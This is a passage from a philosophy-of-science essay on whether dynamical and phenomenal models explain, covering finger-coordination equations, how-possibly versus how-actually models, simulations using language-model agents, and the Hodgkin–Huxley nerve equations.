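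There is more to the story, though. As *Movement Coordination* (2009), an encyclopedia article, points out, one can derive the equation from a model of coupled nonlinear oscillators. In that model each finger is an oscillator with a position *x* and a velocity *v*, and the first finger feels a coupling force from the second:

*(v₁ − v₂) [α + β(x₁ − x₂)²]*

with *α* negative and *β* positive. The second finger feels the same force in the opposite direction. If both fingers swing with an amplitude *A*, averaging over a cycle gives

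*a = −α − βA²/2*  and  *b = βA²/8*

The condition *b/a* > 1/4 then becomes *βA²* > −*α*. People make smaller movements when they move faster, so *A* shrinks as the tempo rises, until the anti-phase pattern becomes unstable.

Here *a* and *b* stand for the size of the movements and the strength of the link between the fingers. The size of the movements is again observable behaviour. The link is inside the body, but the model does not specify whether it runs through fibres between the two halves of the brain, through the spinal cord, or both. Researchers have extended the model to an arm and a leg, to a limb and a metronome, and to two people. Two people who watch each other move have no nerves in common, so the link must be different in each case. The equation for *φ* on its own is a phenomenal model, while the pair of oscillators is closer to a mechanism sketch because it includes two real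 components but does not specify how they are connected.

### The case for explaining without components

Some cognitive scientists don't regard this as a gap. *Dynamicists* study cognition with equations for how a system changes over time, and many think these equations explain without referring to components. Chemero and Silberstein (2008), in *After the Philosophy of Mind*, treat dynamical explanation as a distinct style, alongside two mechanistic ones. Stepp, Chemero and Turvey (2011), in *Philosophy for the Rest of Cognitive Science*, aim to show that this style is genuinely explanatory.

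Their main example is the daily rhythm of living things. A mechanist explains it in fruit flies by a gene called *per*. The cell makes a protein from the gene, the protein builds up and shuts the gene off, and then the protein breaks down and the gene starts again. Stepp and colleagues offer a pair of equations instead:

*dx/dt = f(x)*
*dy/dt = g(y) + k(x − y_τ)*

Here *x* is the cycle of light and dark, *y* is the organism's rhythm, *k* is the strength of the coupling, and *y_τ* is the value of *y* a time *τ* earlier. Such a system can run ahead of its driver. For example, if *f* and *g* are the same and *y* is already ahead of *x* by exactly *τ*, then *y_τ* equals *x*, the coupling term is zero, and *y* keeps following the same law as *x* with the same lead. The organism anticipates dawn without storing any prediction of it. In simulations in which *f* and *g* differed, Stepp and colleagues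 switched off the driving cycle, and the rhythm faded abruptly or gradually depending on *k*, as rhythms do in plants, bacteria and birds kept under constant conditions. When they switched to a driver with a different phase, the rhythm took a while to catch up, as happens in jet lag.

They call this an explanation because the equations yield predictions, support claims about what would happen under untried conditions, and unify different phenomena. The finger equation is their best example of unification. Researchers have added terms to it for random noise and for differences between the limbs, and have applied it to learning, handedness, speech, the coordination of two people and the activity of brain areas during perception.

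The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks Ptolemy predicted the planets' motions without explaining them. Walmsley (2008), in *Explanation in dynamical cognitive science*, accepts the comparison to older theories of explanation. He argues that the finger model explains in just the way Hempel and Oppenheim described, by derivation from a law. But under that account, a falling barometer reading also explains a storm.

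The second reason is better. An experimenter can change the tempo, and changing it makes the fingers switch. If someone asks why a volunteer's fingers fell into phase at a particular moment, "because the metronome sped up past the critical rate" is a good etiological explanation, and the equation supports it in the way the gas law supports an explanation of a bursting balloon. But this explanation doesn't show why fingers have a critical rate. Zednik adds that the equation can't be used to work out which systems it applies to. Human legs, for example, swing in anti-phase during both walking and running, and runners don't start hopping with both feet together at any speed. Predicting that fingers would obey the equation and legs would not requires knowing how each pair of limbs is connected and what else constrains it.

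Appeals to unification face the same difficulty. Strikingly, one equation fits both two fingers and two people, and a description of the nerves between two hands wouldn't explain why. Part of the reason is mathematical, since any two similar oscillators with a symmetrical link will tend to produce the lowest terms of the same series. But to apply this reason to a given pair, we have to know that they are oscillators with such a link, which is a claim about components and organisation, however abstract.

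Gervais (2015), in *Mechanistic and non-mechanistic varieties of dynamical models in cognitive science*, agrees that prediction, support for what-if claims and unification aren't enough, and proposes understanding as a fourth reason to count dynamical models as explanations. Anyone who pictures a valley flattening out can see why the fingers won't switch back, without solving an equation. Gervais concedes that one may doubt whether understanding is sufficient for explanation, but argues that such models are at least more than descriptions. That seems right. Treating understanding as sufficient would again count too many models as explanations, since Ptolemy's circles also give people a vivid sense of why Mars turns back.

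### Did Kelso change his mind?

Kaplan and Craver also argued from what dynamicists do. Kelso and others went on to study how the finger pattern arises from the brain, and Kaplan and Craver took this as a sign that Kelso now recognised the importance of mechanisms. Lamb and Chemero call this the "Scott Freaking Kelso Argument" and think it misreads the research.

The 1998 model by Viktor Jirsa, Armin Fuchs and Kelso treats the cortex as a continuous sheet in which waves and pulses of neural activity produce each other. Three regions of the sheet connect to the outside: one receives sound, one drives a finger, and one receives signals from the finger's movement. Jirsa, Fuchs and Kelso applied the model to magnetic recordings of brain activity in people tapping a finger in time with a tone.

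Lamb and Chemero deny that this is a mechanistic model. In their view, a mechanism has discrete parts whose interactions are linear or weakly nonlinear, so each part can be studied separately. But the regions of the sheet affect one another so strongly that the behaviour of one can't be defined without the others, and the pattern of the whole constrains what each region does.

Lamb and Chemero are right that a scientist can look for the neural basis of a law without conceding that the law explained nothing. Their argument about mechanisms is weaker, because 3M does not require linearity. Clause (b) requires causal relations among components, and relations can be causal even if they run both ways and are not additive. The model has variables for the activity of the regions that receive sound and those that move fingers, and equations for how they influence one another. Lamb and Chemero say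 in a footnote that many scientists use "mechanism" to mean only that features of a model map onto features of a physical system, and that they have no quarrel with this usage. That is close to what Kaplan and Craver ask for, and much of the remaining disagreement is about who gets to use the word.

### Dynamical models with components

Zednik does not choose between the two camps. He compares the mathematics of dynamical systems to a language, which people can use to describe laws, mechanisms and many other things. He accepts that the finger equation expresses a law, but gives two examples of dynamical models that describe mechanisms.

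The first concerns a mistake that babies make. An experimenter hides a toy at place A several times, and the baby reaches for it there. Then the experimenter hides it at place B in full view, and a baby of seven to twelve months often reaches for A again. Esther Thelen and colleagues modelled this in 2001 with an equation for the activation *u* at each point *x* of a "motor planning field", whose points correspond to places where the baby could reach:

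*τ du/dt = −u + S(x, t) + g[u(x′)]*

The baby reaches to a location when activation there passes a threshold. The term *g* governs how strongly points in the field excite or inhibit their neighbours, and Thelen and colleagues change it to represent older infants, who no longer make the mistake. The input *S* combines the fixed layout of the task, the cue the experimenter gives on this trial, and a memory of earlier reaches by adding them together. In a younger infant, the memory of reaching to A can outlast the effect of the cue at B.

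Zednik treats the three inputs as operations of a mechanism and the model as a sketch of it. The model at least includes claims about what goes on inside the baby, which the finger equation doesn't. Whether it meets 3M depends on whether babies have such a field and memory trace. Thelen and colleagues meant to speculate about where in the brain the field might be, so at that stage the mapping was a hypothesis.

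Randall Beer's 2003 model has no such uncertainty, because the system it describes is itself a simulation. An agent with 14 model neurons moves left and right while an object falls towards it. Beer used simulated evolution to set the connections, until the agent could catch circles and avoid diamonds. The agent scanned from side to side before it settled, which nobody had designed it to do. Sixteen equations specify the whole system, one for each neuron, one for the agent's position and one for the object's height.

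Because these equations define the system, each variable maps onto a part or property of it, and each dependency onto a causal relation. They meet even the strictest reading of 3M, with no detail missing. But as Zednik points out, the equations alone don't make clear why the agent scans. Beer had to divide the system into two interacting parts, the agent with its brain and the environment, and work out which way the agent would tend to move from every relative position. Then he could show how the agent overshoots the object or turns back, depending on how long it spends in each region. He also traced the agent's tendencies to four of its five interneurons, and found that the fifth, which the equations include in the same way as the others, played no significant role.

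## What separates a how-possibly model from a how-actually model?

Thelen and colleagues' model of infant reaching depends on a planning field that may or may not exist in a baby's brain. Mechanists grade models by how far researchers have settled questions like this one. Machamer and colleagues wrote of describing how something possibly, plausibly or actually works, and Craver made this into a scale:

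- A *how-possibly* model is a loosely constrained conjecture about parts and activities that could produce the phenomenon. Its makers may have no idea whether the parts exist.
- A *how-plausibly* model is more or less consistent with what researchers already know about the parts, their activities and their organisation.
- A *how-actually* model describes the real parts, activities and organisation that produce the phenomenon.

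A phenomenal model such as Balmer's formula has no place on this scale, because nobody offers it as a conjecture about a mechanism.

One of Craver's computing examples is the slide rule, a pair of sticks with numbers marked at distances proportional to their logarithms. Since log *ab* = log *a* + log *b*, one can multiply 2 by 3 by laying a length of 0.301 (log 2) end to end with a length of 0.477 (log 3) and reading the number at 0.778, which is 6. If a psychologist proposed that people multiply by adding lengths in their heads, that would be a how-possibly model but not a how-actually one, since most people don't multiply that way.

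His other example is a simulation of part of the visual system in LISP, a programming language that stores data as lists. Two of its basic operations, CAR and CDR, return the first item of a list and the rest of the list. A programmer can use them without supposing that neurons do the same, and still seriously propose that one stage of vision finds edges and passes them to the next. So to judge the program as a model, we need to know both its code and which of its features the programmer takes to have counterparts in the brain.

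### Conjectures and sketches

Craver's scale from sketches to complete descriptions is easy to confuse with the distinction between how-possibly and how-actually models, since researchers often fill in detail as they gather evidence. In the history of protein synthesis that Machamer and colleagues recount, detail and evidence did not always increase together.

Proteins are chains of amino acids in a definite order, but in the early 1950s nobody knew how a cell sets that order. In 1953 the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew a diagram in which the molecule ATP supplies energy, the amino acids become activated, and they join into chains at particles called microsomes. The steps in the diagram were correct, but none of them put the amino acids in order.

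In 1954, James Watson drew a diagram that did include such a step. The physicist George Gamow had suggested that amino acids fit into holes along the DNA helix. Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule, because biochemists had evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, not directly on DNA. The bases around each hole would determine its shape, each amino acid would drop into a hole that fitted it, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond.

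Watson's proposal was detailed and fit the evidence of the time, but it was wrong. Researchers soon found that the proportions of bases in DNA vary greatly between species, while those in ribosomal RNA, which makes up most of a cell's RNA, hardly vary. Similar RNA would have similar holes, which couldn't produce the very different orders of amino acids in different proteins.

| | Sketch | Detailed description |
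|---|---|---|
| **Conjecture** | Nerves carry signals by vibrating internally | Watson's holes in RNA |
| **Correct and well supported** | Zamecnik's diagram of 1953 | The modern account, in which transfer RNAs bring amino acids to the ribosome and pair with the bases of messenger RNA |

Machamer and colleagues say that the vibrations and the holes both make the phenomena they are meant to explain intelligible, although neither explanation is correct. As with Ptolemy's circles, the fact that an explanation is intelligible is not evidence that it is true.

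They also distinguish a sketch from a *schema*, which is an abstract description that researchers can fill in with known parts and activities. Watson's later diagram, in which DNA leads to RNA and RNA to protein, looks as bare as many sketches, but it is a schema because biologists can describe the steps behind each arrow.

A sketch is most misleading when its wording hides its gaps. Craver calls the words that do this *filler terms*, and his examples include "encode", "process", "inhibit" and "represent". They are harmless if everyone treats them as placeholders, or if somebody can replace them with a known activity. For example, a biologist can replace "codes for" in "DNA codes for proteins" with a description of how three bases in a row specify one amino acid. But "the brain encodes the scene" may mean only that a scene goes in and some later behaviour depends on it. To test a suspected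 filler term, one can cross it out and try to replace it. In "the surround inhibits the ganglion cell", "inhibits" was a filler term until researchers could name the horizontal and amacrine cells that do the inhibiting.

### Evidence, truth or type of explanation?

Craver defines how-possibly models by their weak evidence and how-actually models by their truth, so one model can be both. In the mid-1950s Francis Crick reasoned that small adaptor molecules might carry amino acids into place by bonding with the bases of RNA. Nobody had identified such molecules, but they exist, and biologists now call them transfer RNAs. Crick's conjecture was true before there was good evidence for it. It seems best to say that a model is how-actually if it is true, and that we are justified in calling it that when we have good evidence for it.

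*Models and Explanation* (Bokulich 2017) quotes Robert Brandon, a philosopher of biology, who treats the difference between how-possibly and how-actually explanations as purely a matter of evidence. On his view, a how-possibly explanation includes at least one speculative condition, and it moves along a continuum towards how-actually as biologists find support for that condition.

The phrase "how-possibly" originally described explanations in history that show why an event was not impossible after all, a use William Dray introduced in 1957. For example, William of Orange set sail from the Netherlands on 11 November 1688 and landed in England on 5 November. England still used the old calendar, which was ten days behind. This difference fully explains how William could land on an earlier date than he left, but not why he invaded. Dray contrasted such explanations with Hempel's, which are supposed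 to show why an event had to happen.

Hempel denied that how-possibly explanation was a separate type of explanation. He used the term *potential explanation* for one that has the right logical form but may have false premises. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* likewise distinguishes between removing an apparent contradiction and offering a potential account of how something came about. Craver's how-possibly models offer potential accounts, so his idea is closer to Hempel's, although he uses Dray's phrase.

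Patrick Forber revived the view that there are different types of explanation, which answer different questions. For the peacock's tail, what Forber calls a *global* how-possibly explanation addresses whether selection could ever favour a costly ornament in an idealised population. A *local* one addresses whether selection could have produced this tail, given what we know about peacocks. A third question is why the tail in fact evolved, and Forber regards Brandon's how-possibly explanations as only tentative answers to it. Bokulich doubts that global and local explanations are separate categories, since they may be two ends of a spectrum.

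Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, puts the difference in the claim itself. A how-actually explanation has the form "*p* because *q*", while a how-possibly explanation has the form

*◇(p because q)*

where ◇ means "it is possible that". An example in Verreault-Julien's *Understanding With Models* is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard model of segregated cities. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter with too few neighbours of its own kind. The board sorted itself into separate blocks even when each counter needed only a few similar neighbours. Nobody had doubted that cities could be segregated, so the model doesn't fit Dray's account. What people had doubted was that mild preferences could produce segregation without strong prejudice.

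On this view, we can have excellent evidence that mild preferences could segregate a city and no evidence that they segregated Chicago. That seems right, and it gives how-possibly models a value of their own. The view is compatible with Brandon's continuum, because the two concern evidence for different claims. Verreault-Julien (2023), in *Toy models, dispositions, and the power to explain*, adds that a model can represent both *p* and *q* accurately and still offer only a possible explanation. For example, the people in a segregated town might have exactly the preferences in Schelling's model, yet the town might be segregated because banks refused loans to one group. Finding a model's parts in the world is therefore not enough to show that they produced the phenomenon.

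Whether a model counts as how-possibly also depends on the kind of possibility we mean. The laws of nature permit a solid gold ball more than a kilometre across, even if none exists, but not a uranium ball of that size, because it would set off a chain reaction before anyone finished it. Rudyard Kipling's story that the camel got its hump by saying "Humph!" contains no logical contradiction, so it would count as a how-possibly explanation if logical possibility were enough. To exclude it, we have to require that the proposed cause could really have the effect. We also can't treat everything compatible with our present knowledge as possible, because then the less we knew, the more possible explanations we would have.

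*How to Explain How-Possibly* distinguishes showing that something is possible from explaining how it is possible. For example, a photograph of a climber on top of a cliff shows that people can get up there, but not how.

### Stripes in the desert

Craver writes that a how-actually model must "correctly characterize the details", and Bokulich reads this as making the distinction depend partly on how much detail a model has. A more charitable reading is that any details the model includes must be correct. Either way, *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes* (Bokulich 2014) gives a good reason to keep a model's detail separate from the evidence for it.

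Tiger bush is vegetation that grows in regular bands separated by bare ground in semi-arid places such as southwest Niger. The bands form with many kinds of plants and soils, and they don't follow unevenness in the ground. Several idealised models reproduce them. Broadly, plants in these models help their close neighbours, for instance by letting rain soak into the soil, but compete for water with plants farther away. The models differ in how this happens. In *Turing models*, whatever promotes growth spreads less far than whatever hinders it. In *differential-flow models*, water moves across the ground much faster than the plants spread.

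Bokulich argues that the more abstractly scientists describe the mechanism, the easier it is to establish that it is the actual one. They can be confident of the broad account while the finer versions remain how-possibly. Part of the reason is simple probability. If *A* is the broad account and *B* is a particular way of filling it in, then

*P(A and B) ≤ P(A)*

so a more detailed version can never be more probable than the broad account it includes. This doesn't make the abstract model a better explanation of everything. It may explain why there are stripes at all, but someone who wants to know how a particular slope in Niger gets its stripes needs the details, and for those there may be only conjectures.

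### Why a good fit can't promote a model

Multiplication also shows why researchers can't move a model up the scale by fitting it to behaviour. Suppose a pupil multiplies numbers from 1 to 9 without error. The pupil may have memorised the times tables. But there is another method, which people once used with printed tables of quarter squares:

*ab = (a + b)²/4 − (a − b)²/4*

For 7 × 8, this gives 56.25 − 0.25 = 56. The two methods give the same answer to every question, so even a complete record of questions and answers wouldn't show which one the pupil uses.

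Other observations would help show which method a pupil uses. Suppose an injury erases one stored number. A pupil who had memorised the tables and lost the entry for 7 × 8 would still know 6 × 9. A pupil who used quarter squares and lost the entry for 15 would fail at both, because 7 + 8 and 6 + 9 both make 15. Ordinary mistakes also give clues to the method. Someone who misreads a slide rule gets an answer close to 56, such as 55 or 57. People who get 7 × 8 wrong often say 48 or 63, which are products from neighbouring rows of the table.

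Craver makes a similar argument about the *action potential*, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve fibre. The pulse rises as sodium ions rush into the cell through channels in its membrane. Two conjectured mechanisms might account equally well for a normal pulse, so he recommends looking further:

- *Inhibiting conditions* prevent the phenomenon. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, stops the pulse by blocking sodium channels. Removing the sodium from the fluid around the cell stops it too. A good model should account for both failures.
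- *Modulating conditions* change the phenomenon without preventing it. Researchers should be able to work out from the model what happens in a thicker fibre, or in one with more channels per stretch of membrane.
- *Non-standard conditions* hardly ever occur outside a laboratory. With a device called a voltage clamp, for example, experimenters hold the voltage across the membrane fixed, which never happens in a living squid.
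- *By-products* are side effects that do nothing for the phenomenon. When sodium channels open, a very small amount of charge moves within the membrane. This "gating charge" apparently plays no part in signalling, but a correct model of the channel has to account for it.

In the textbook model that Craver describes, the gating charge comes from a positively charged spiral in the channel protein, which rotates as the channel opens. He reports that the charge the spiral would carry across the membrane equals the measured charge. This is good evidence against any model in which nothing charged moves. But all the rival models of the voltage sensor at the time could account for the gating charge, so measuring it couldn't show which was right. Most evidence of this kind supports a model by ruling out other mechanisms, and it can rule out only those that somebody has thought of.

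Wider testing also has a limit, because it still compares the model only with what the system does, and a modeller can keep adding parts until the two match, as astronomers could keep adding epicycles. Eventually researchers have to look for the parts in the system itself. Hodgkin and Huxley, who modelled the action potential in 1952, refused to treat the success of their equations as evidence for the gating particles they had in mind.

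### Grading simulated societies

*Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) turns these distinctions into a checklist for simulations. An *agent-based model* simulates many individuals to see what patterns their interactions produce, as Schelling's checkerboard does. Modellers traditionally wrote the individuals' rules themselves. Some now let a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text, decide what each agent does. These modellers can get a realistic pattern without specifying, or even knowing, what produces it.

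The checklist has four parts: a simulation *S*, a target phenomenon *T*, the modeller's intent *I*, and evidence *E*. The intent includes a hypothesis about how the phenomenon arises and a mapping from the simulation to the world, which Zhao and colleagues relate to 3M. Each level of their scale adds one part, and they illustrate it with a hypothetical study of polarisation on social media:

| Level | Parts | What the researchers do |
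|---|---|---|
| 0 | *S* | Let language-model agents post and reply on a simulated network, with no particular phenomenon in view |
| 1 | *S, T* | Define polarisation as a clustering of sentiment scores, and get the agents to produce it |
| 2 | *S, T, I* | Propose that users engage with posts they agree with, and that the feed amplifies those posts |
| 3 | *S, T, I, E* | Set the agents' opinions from survey data, copy a real platform's ranking rule, and test what happens when the feed amplifies less |

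Level 1 models are phenomenal, and Level 2 models are how-possibly. Level 3 is a gradient that leads towards an ideal, Ω, at which no doubt about the mechanism would remain. Zhao and colleagues think nobody can reach it. One reason is that a test never bears on a hypothesis in isolation, so a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Another, which they take from Bokulich, is that settling a mechanism at one level of abstraction raises new how-possibly questions at the next.

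The lower half of the scale addresses a real problem. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Larooij and a co-author, which found that 22 of 35 studies relied mainly on "believability", or people's or language models' judgements of whether the output seemed realistic. Such judgements show at most that the simulation can generate the pattern, which it might do because somebody wrote prompts that made the agents hostile. Zhao and colleagues also found that researchers often show that individual agents work properly, such as by remembering facts, and then treat this as support for a claim about the whole society.

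The upper half is less discriminating. Any relevant evidence is enough to reach Level 3, and each field must judge its strength for itself. By this standard, Watson's holes would have reached Level 3 in 1954. The kind of evidence also matters. If the researchers weaken the simulated feed and polarisation falls, they have learned what polarisation depends on in their simulation, but they need results from a real platform to learn whether it depends on the same thing among real users.

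## Did the Hodgkin–Huxley equations explain the nerve impulse?

Philosophers have debated these distinctions mostly using one example, the equations for the nerve impulse that the Cambridge physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952. The equations predict the impulse very well, and Hodgkin and Huxley won a Nobel Prize for the work in 1963.

The inside of a resting nerve cell is negative relative to the outside, typically by 60 to 70 millivolts (mV). In an action potential, the voltage rises to about +35 mV, falls to slightly below its resting level and then recovers, all within a few milliseconds. Huxley (2002) recalled pushing an electrode down the inside of a squid's giant nerve fibre with Hodgkin before the Second World War and finding about −45 mV at rest and +40 mV at the peak. The rise past zero was puzzling because many physiologists had supposed that the membrane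 briefly lets all ions through, which would bring the voltage only to about zero.

Sodium offered a way out. Sea water contains roughly nine times as much of it as the inside of the fibre does. If the membrane let only sodium through, the positive ions would flow in until the voltage held them back. The Nernst equation, from physical chemistry, gives the voltage at which that happens:

*E = 25 mV × ln(concentration outside / concentration inside)*

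If sodium is 9 times as concentrated outside the cell as inside, its balance point is about +55 mV. Potassium is more concentrated inside, and its balance point is near −75 mV. If a membrane let sodium through first and potassium shortly afterwards, its voltage would rise towards +55 mV and then fall back towards −75 mV. Hodgkin and Huxley needed to find out whether a real membrane does this, and with what timing.

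### Holding the voltage still

In a working nerve, the voltage affects how easily ions cross the membrane, the ions carry current, and the current changes the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with a voltage clamp, which they adapted from a design by Kenneth Cole and George Marmont. A feedback amplifier supplied the current needed to hold the membrane at a chosen voltage. Once the voltage was steady, ions carried all the current they measured.

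To separate the sodium and potassium currents, Hodgkin and Huxley repeated the measurements after replacing sodium in the bath with choline, which hardly crosses the membrane. They worked out each current by comparing the two records. They then divided each current by its driving force, the difference between the actual voltage and that ion's balance point. The result is the *conductance*, a measure of how easily the ion crosses the membrane.

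When Hodgkin and Huxley raised the voltage and held it there, the sodium conductance rose quickly and then fell by itself, while the potassium conductance rose more slowly and stayed up. When they lowered the sodium concentration outside the cell, the sodium current flowed outwards instead of inwards at the same voltage, but its time course kept the same form. So the voltage, rather than the current, controlled the conductance.

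### The equation and its imagined particles

Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, put these results into one equation for the total current *I* through a patch of membrane:

*I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴ (V − V_K) + G_Na m³h (V − V_Na) + G_L (V − V_L)*

*V* is the voltage measured from its resting level. The first term is the current that charges the membrane, which stores charge like a capacitor with capacitance *C*. The second term is the potassium current and the third is the sodium current. In both, *G* is the largest conductance the membrane can have for that ion, and the bracket is the driving force. The last term is a small leak current of chloride and other ions.

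Everything that makes a nerve more interesting than a leaky battery is in *n*, *m* and *h*. They vary between 0 and 1 and set how much of each maximum conductance is available at a given moment. Each obeys an equation of the same form, such as

*dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn*

where *α* and *β* depend only on the voltage.

Hodgkin and Huxley chose the powers to fit the shapes of their curves. The potassium conductance starts to rise after a delay but begins to fall at once. If *n* climbs from 0 towards 1, it reaches 0.18 after a fifth of its time constant, but *n*⁴ is only 0.001, so the conductance has barely risen. If *n* falls from 1 towards 0 instead, after the same interval it is 0.82 and *n*⁴ has already dropped to 0.45. A fifth or sixth power might have matched the delay better, but they didn't think the improvement was worth the extra complication.

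Hodgkin and Huxley could have described the sodium conductance with one variable that obeys a second-order equation or with two variables that each obey a simpler first-order equation. They used two variables because that was easier to apply to the data. The variable *m* accounts for the rise of the conductance and *h* for its later fall, or *inactivation*.

They then offered a physical picture "for the sake of illustration". Sodium can cross at a site in the membrane only if three activating particles have moved into position and no inactivating particle blocks the way. If *m* is the probability that any one activating particle is in place, *h* is the probability that the site is unblocked, and the particles move independently, then *m³h* is the probability that the site is open. For *m* = 0.9 and *h* = 0.5,

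*m³h = 0.9³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.36*

and sodium can cross at about 36 per cent of the sites. At rest, the fitted equations give *m* ≈ 0.053 and *h* ≈ 0.60, so only about one site in 11,000 is open.

### What the fit could support

Hodgkin and Huxley took the constants from clamp records alone and then calculated what an unclamped nerve should do. To find the speed of a travelling impulse, they had to guess it and solve the equations step by step. If the guess was wrong, the calculated voltage diverged towards plus or minus infinity, and they tried another. The voltage returned to rest when they guessed 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed in the fibre they used for comparison was 21.2 metres per second.

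The calculations also gave roughly the right threshold, the period after an impulse when a second shock fails, and an odd effect in which a nerve fires when an inward current stops. But the calculated peaks were too sharp, because the potassium conductance rose too early. The equations also predicted too much exchange of potassium ions between the inside and outside of the nerve fibre, which Hodgkin and Huxley could not satisfactorily explain.

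Hodgkin and Huxley drew a two-part conclusion, and philosophers have tended to quote one part or the other. The first is that quite different equations could no doubt have fitted the clamp data and would probably have predicted the nerve's behaviour equally well, so the success of Hodgkin and Huxley's equations was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism of permeability change" they had tentatively had in mind. The second, which they considered established, is that fairly simple voltage-driven changes in permeability, of the kind they had measured, are "a sufficient explanation" of the wide range of phenomena the equations fit.

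The two halves are consistent because changes in permeability explain the impulse, while the particles were a guess about what explains those changes.

### How channels became respectable

The 1952 calculation of potassium exchange had assumed that the ions crossed the membrane independently of one another. In 1955 Hodgkin and Richard Keynes tracked radioactive potassium across the membrane and found that they did not. The ions seemed to move in single file through long pores. Single-file movement reduces the exchange of ions between the two sides, so it probably accounts for at least part of the calculation's unexplained error.

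Even so, the word "channel" was suspect for years. Craver quotes the biophysicist Bertil Hille recalling that, at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used it to first say it had no mechanistic implications. In 1969 Cole read a draft review by Hille and wrote back that he worried Hille might be pushing the channel arguments "pretty far".

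Experimenters gave grounds for using the word by manipulating channels. In 1973 Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas ran a protein-digesting enzyme through the inside of squid nerve fibres. The sodium conductance still rose when they raised the voltage, but it no longer fell afterwards. The enzyme had removed inactivation and left activation working, as if *h* were fixed at 1.

The patch clamp, which appeared in the late 1970s, let researchers record from a spot of membrane so small that it held only a few channels. In 1980 Fred Sigworth and Erwin Neher reported that currents through single sodium channels switched on and off in abrupt steps at random moments. But when they added up several hundred records, the steps blended into a smooth rise and fall like the current Hodgkin and Huxley had measured from a whole fibre.

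Biochemists, meanwhile, had isolated the proteins. In 1984 a Japanese group published the sequence of the electric eel's sodium channel, a single long chain with four similar sections. Each section has a stretch with positive charges at regular intervals. In 1989 researchers neutralised some of these charges and found that the altered channels responded less steeply to voltage. In 1990 Toshinori Hoshi, William Zagotta and Richard Aldrich cut a piece off the end of a fruit fly potassium channel that normally inactivates quickly. The channel stopped inactivating, but inactivation returned when they added the loose piece to the solution. In 1998 Roderick MacKinnon's group used X-rays to work out the structure of a bacterial potassium channel, in which four identical subunits surround a pore.

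### Ptolemy again?

In the 2006 paper, Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy. He argues that *n*, *m* and *h* are mathematical constructs that fit the observations, as epicycles did, and that the activation particles are fictions. Nerves are not made of such particles, or of Swiss cheese, and a working model built from either would not explain the impulse. With the particles, Hodgkin and Huxley had at most a how-possibly sketch.

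He also argues that an equation by itself doesn't distinguish causes from effects, so someone has to specify which variables are causes. For example, a pendulum's length determines how long it takes to swing, but one can rearrange the formula to calculate the length from the swing time.

That is true of any equation, but in this case the clamp experiments had already supplied much of what was missing. When Hodgkin and Huxley changed the voltage, the conductance changed in response. When they held the voltage fixed and changed the size and direction of the sodium current, the conductance followed its usual course. These are interventions in Woodward's sense, which nobody ever performed on an epicycle, and they show that the conductance depends on the voltage and not on the current.

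Craver's verdict is also less settled than the comparison suggests. In a section heading of his 2006 paper, he states that the equations do not explain the action potential. In the text below it, he allows that what Hodgkin and Huxley knew about ions and membranes gave them a partial explanation, and that the equations carry "considerable explanatory weight" once someone adds a circuit diagram and an account of how channels work. In *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's Achievement?*, Levy notices this discrepancy and takes Craver's considered view to be the milder one, that the model is an incomplete explanation. But in a 2011 paper, Kaplan and Craver again used the model as a standard case of prediction without explanation.

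Jim Bogen goes further than Craver. He calls *n*, *m* and *h* "uninterpreted weighting constants" and holds that the equations are, strictly speaking, neither true nor false. *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model* (Bogen 2006) argues that much of their importance comes from helping researchers apply results from squid fibres to other neurons in other settings. This is a good account of one use of the equations, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of Bogen's view, because results from squid would be a poor guide to other neurons unless the equations were at least roughly true of something the cells have in common.

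### Laws and unification

Marcel Weber took the opposite side, at first defending the idea that explaining something means deriving it from laws. He held that biologists explain the impulse by applying laws of physics and chemistry, such as the Nernst equation and Ohm's law (current equals conductance times driving force), to the special conditions in a nerve. Craver replies in *Physical law and mechanistic explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley model* that bringing a phenomenon under physical laws isn't enough to explain it.

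The laws certainly explain part of the impulse. If an experimenter halves the sodium outside the fibre, the Nernst equation puts the sodium balance point about 17 mV lower (25 × ln 2), so the peak should be lower too. Hodgkin and Bernard Katz found in 1949 that diluting the sodium does lower the peak. But an impulse doesn't follow from the laws alone. If the conductances were fixed, the circuit would settle back to rest after a shock, and Hodgkin and Huxley saw little hope of calculating the changes in conductance from first principles. By 2008 Weber accepted that the equations for these changes came from curve fitting, and held that the rest of the model provided the explanation.

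Kenneth Schaffner calls the model an "emergent unifier", which suggests that its value lies in the simplicity that appears when a complicated system is described at a suitable level. Later work supports him on how widely the model applies. In 1971 John Connor and Charles Stevens added a second potassium current to describe neurons in gastropods (snails and their relatives), and modellers have since built equations of the same form for many kinds of cell. But as with the equation for two moving fingers, the equations carry over because of shared components and organisation. The other cells also have voltage-controlled conductances for particular ions, working side by side.

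### A causal reading

Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, defends the model, including its conductance terms, as a causal explanation. Hodgkin and Huxley used causal language throughout, writing for instance that the entry of sodium "causes the rising phase". Pence takes their warning to concern only the choice between one variable and two for sodium. The evidence of the time couldn't settle that choice, but a claim can be causal without decisive evidence for it.

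Their wording was broader than that, since they spoke of equations "of very different form". But Pence is still right on the main point that the equations could be a claim about a mechanism even if their fit is no evidence for one.

Pence also distinguishes *curve fitting*, in which one fits a stock function to data, from *model fitting*, in which one starts with a causal hypothesis and estimates its parameters. He puts Hodgkin and Huxley in the second group, but it seems fairer to put them in between. They had some sort of gate in mind before they wrote the equations, and the formula they chose for *α* in the potassium equation resembles one for a charged particle moving in an electric field. But they admitted that *α* and *β* lacked the symmetry such a theory requires, and for *β* they used the simplest expression that fitted reasonably well.

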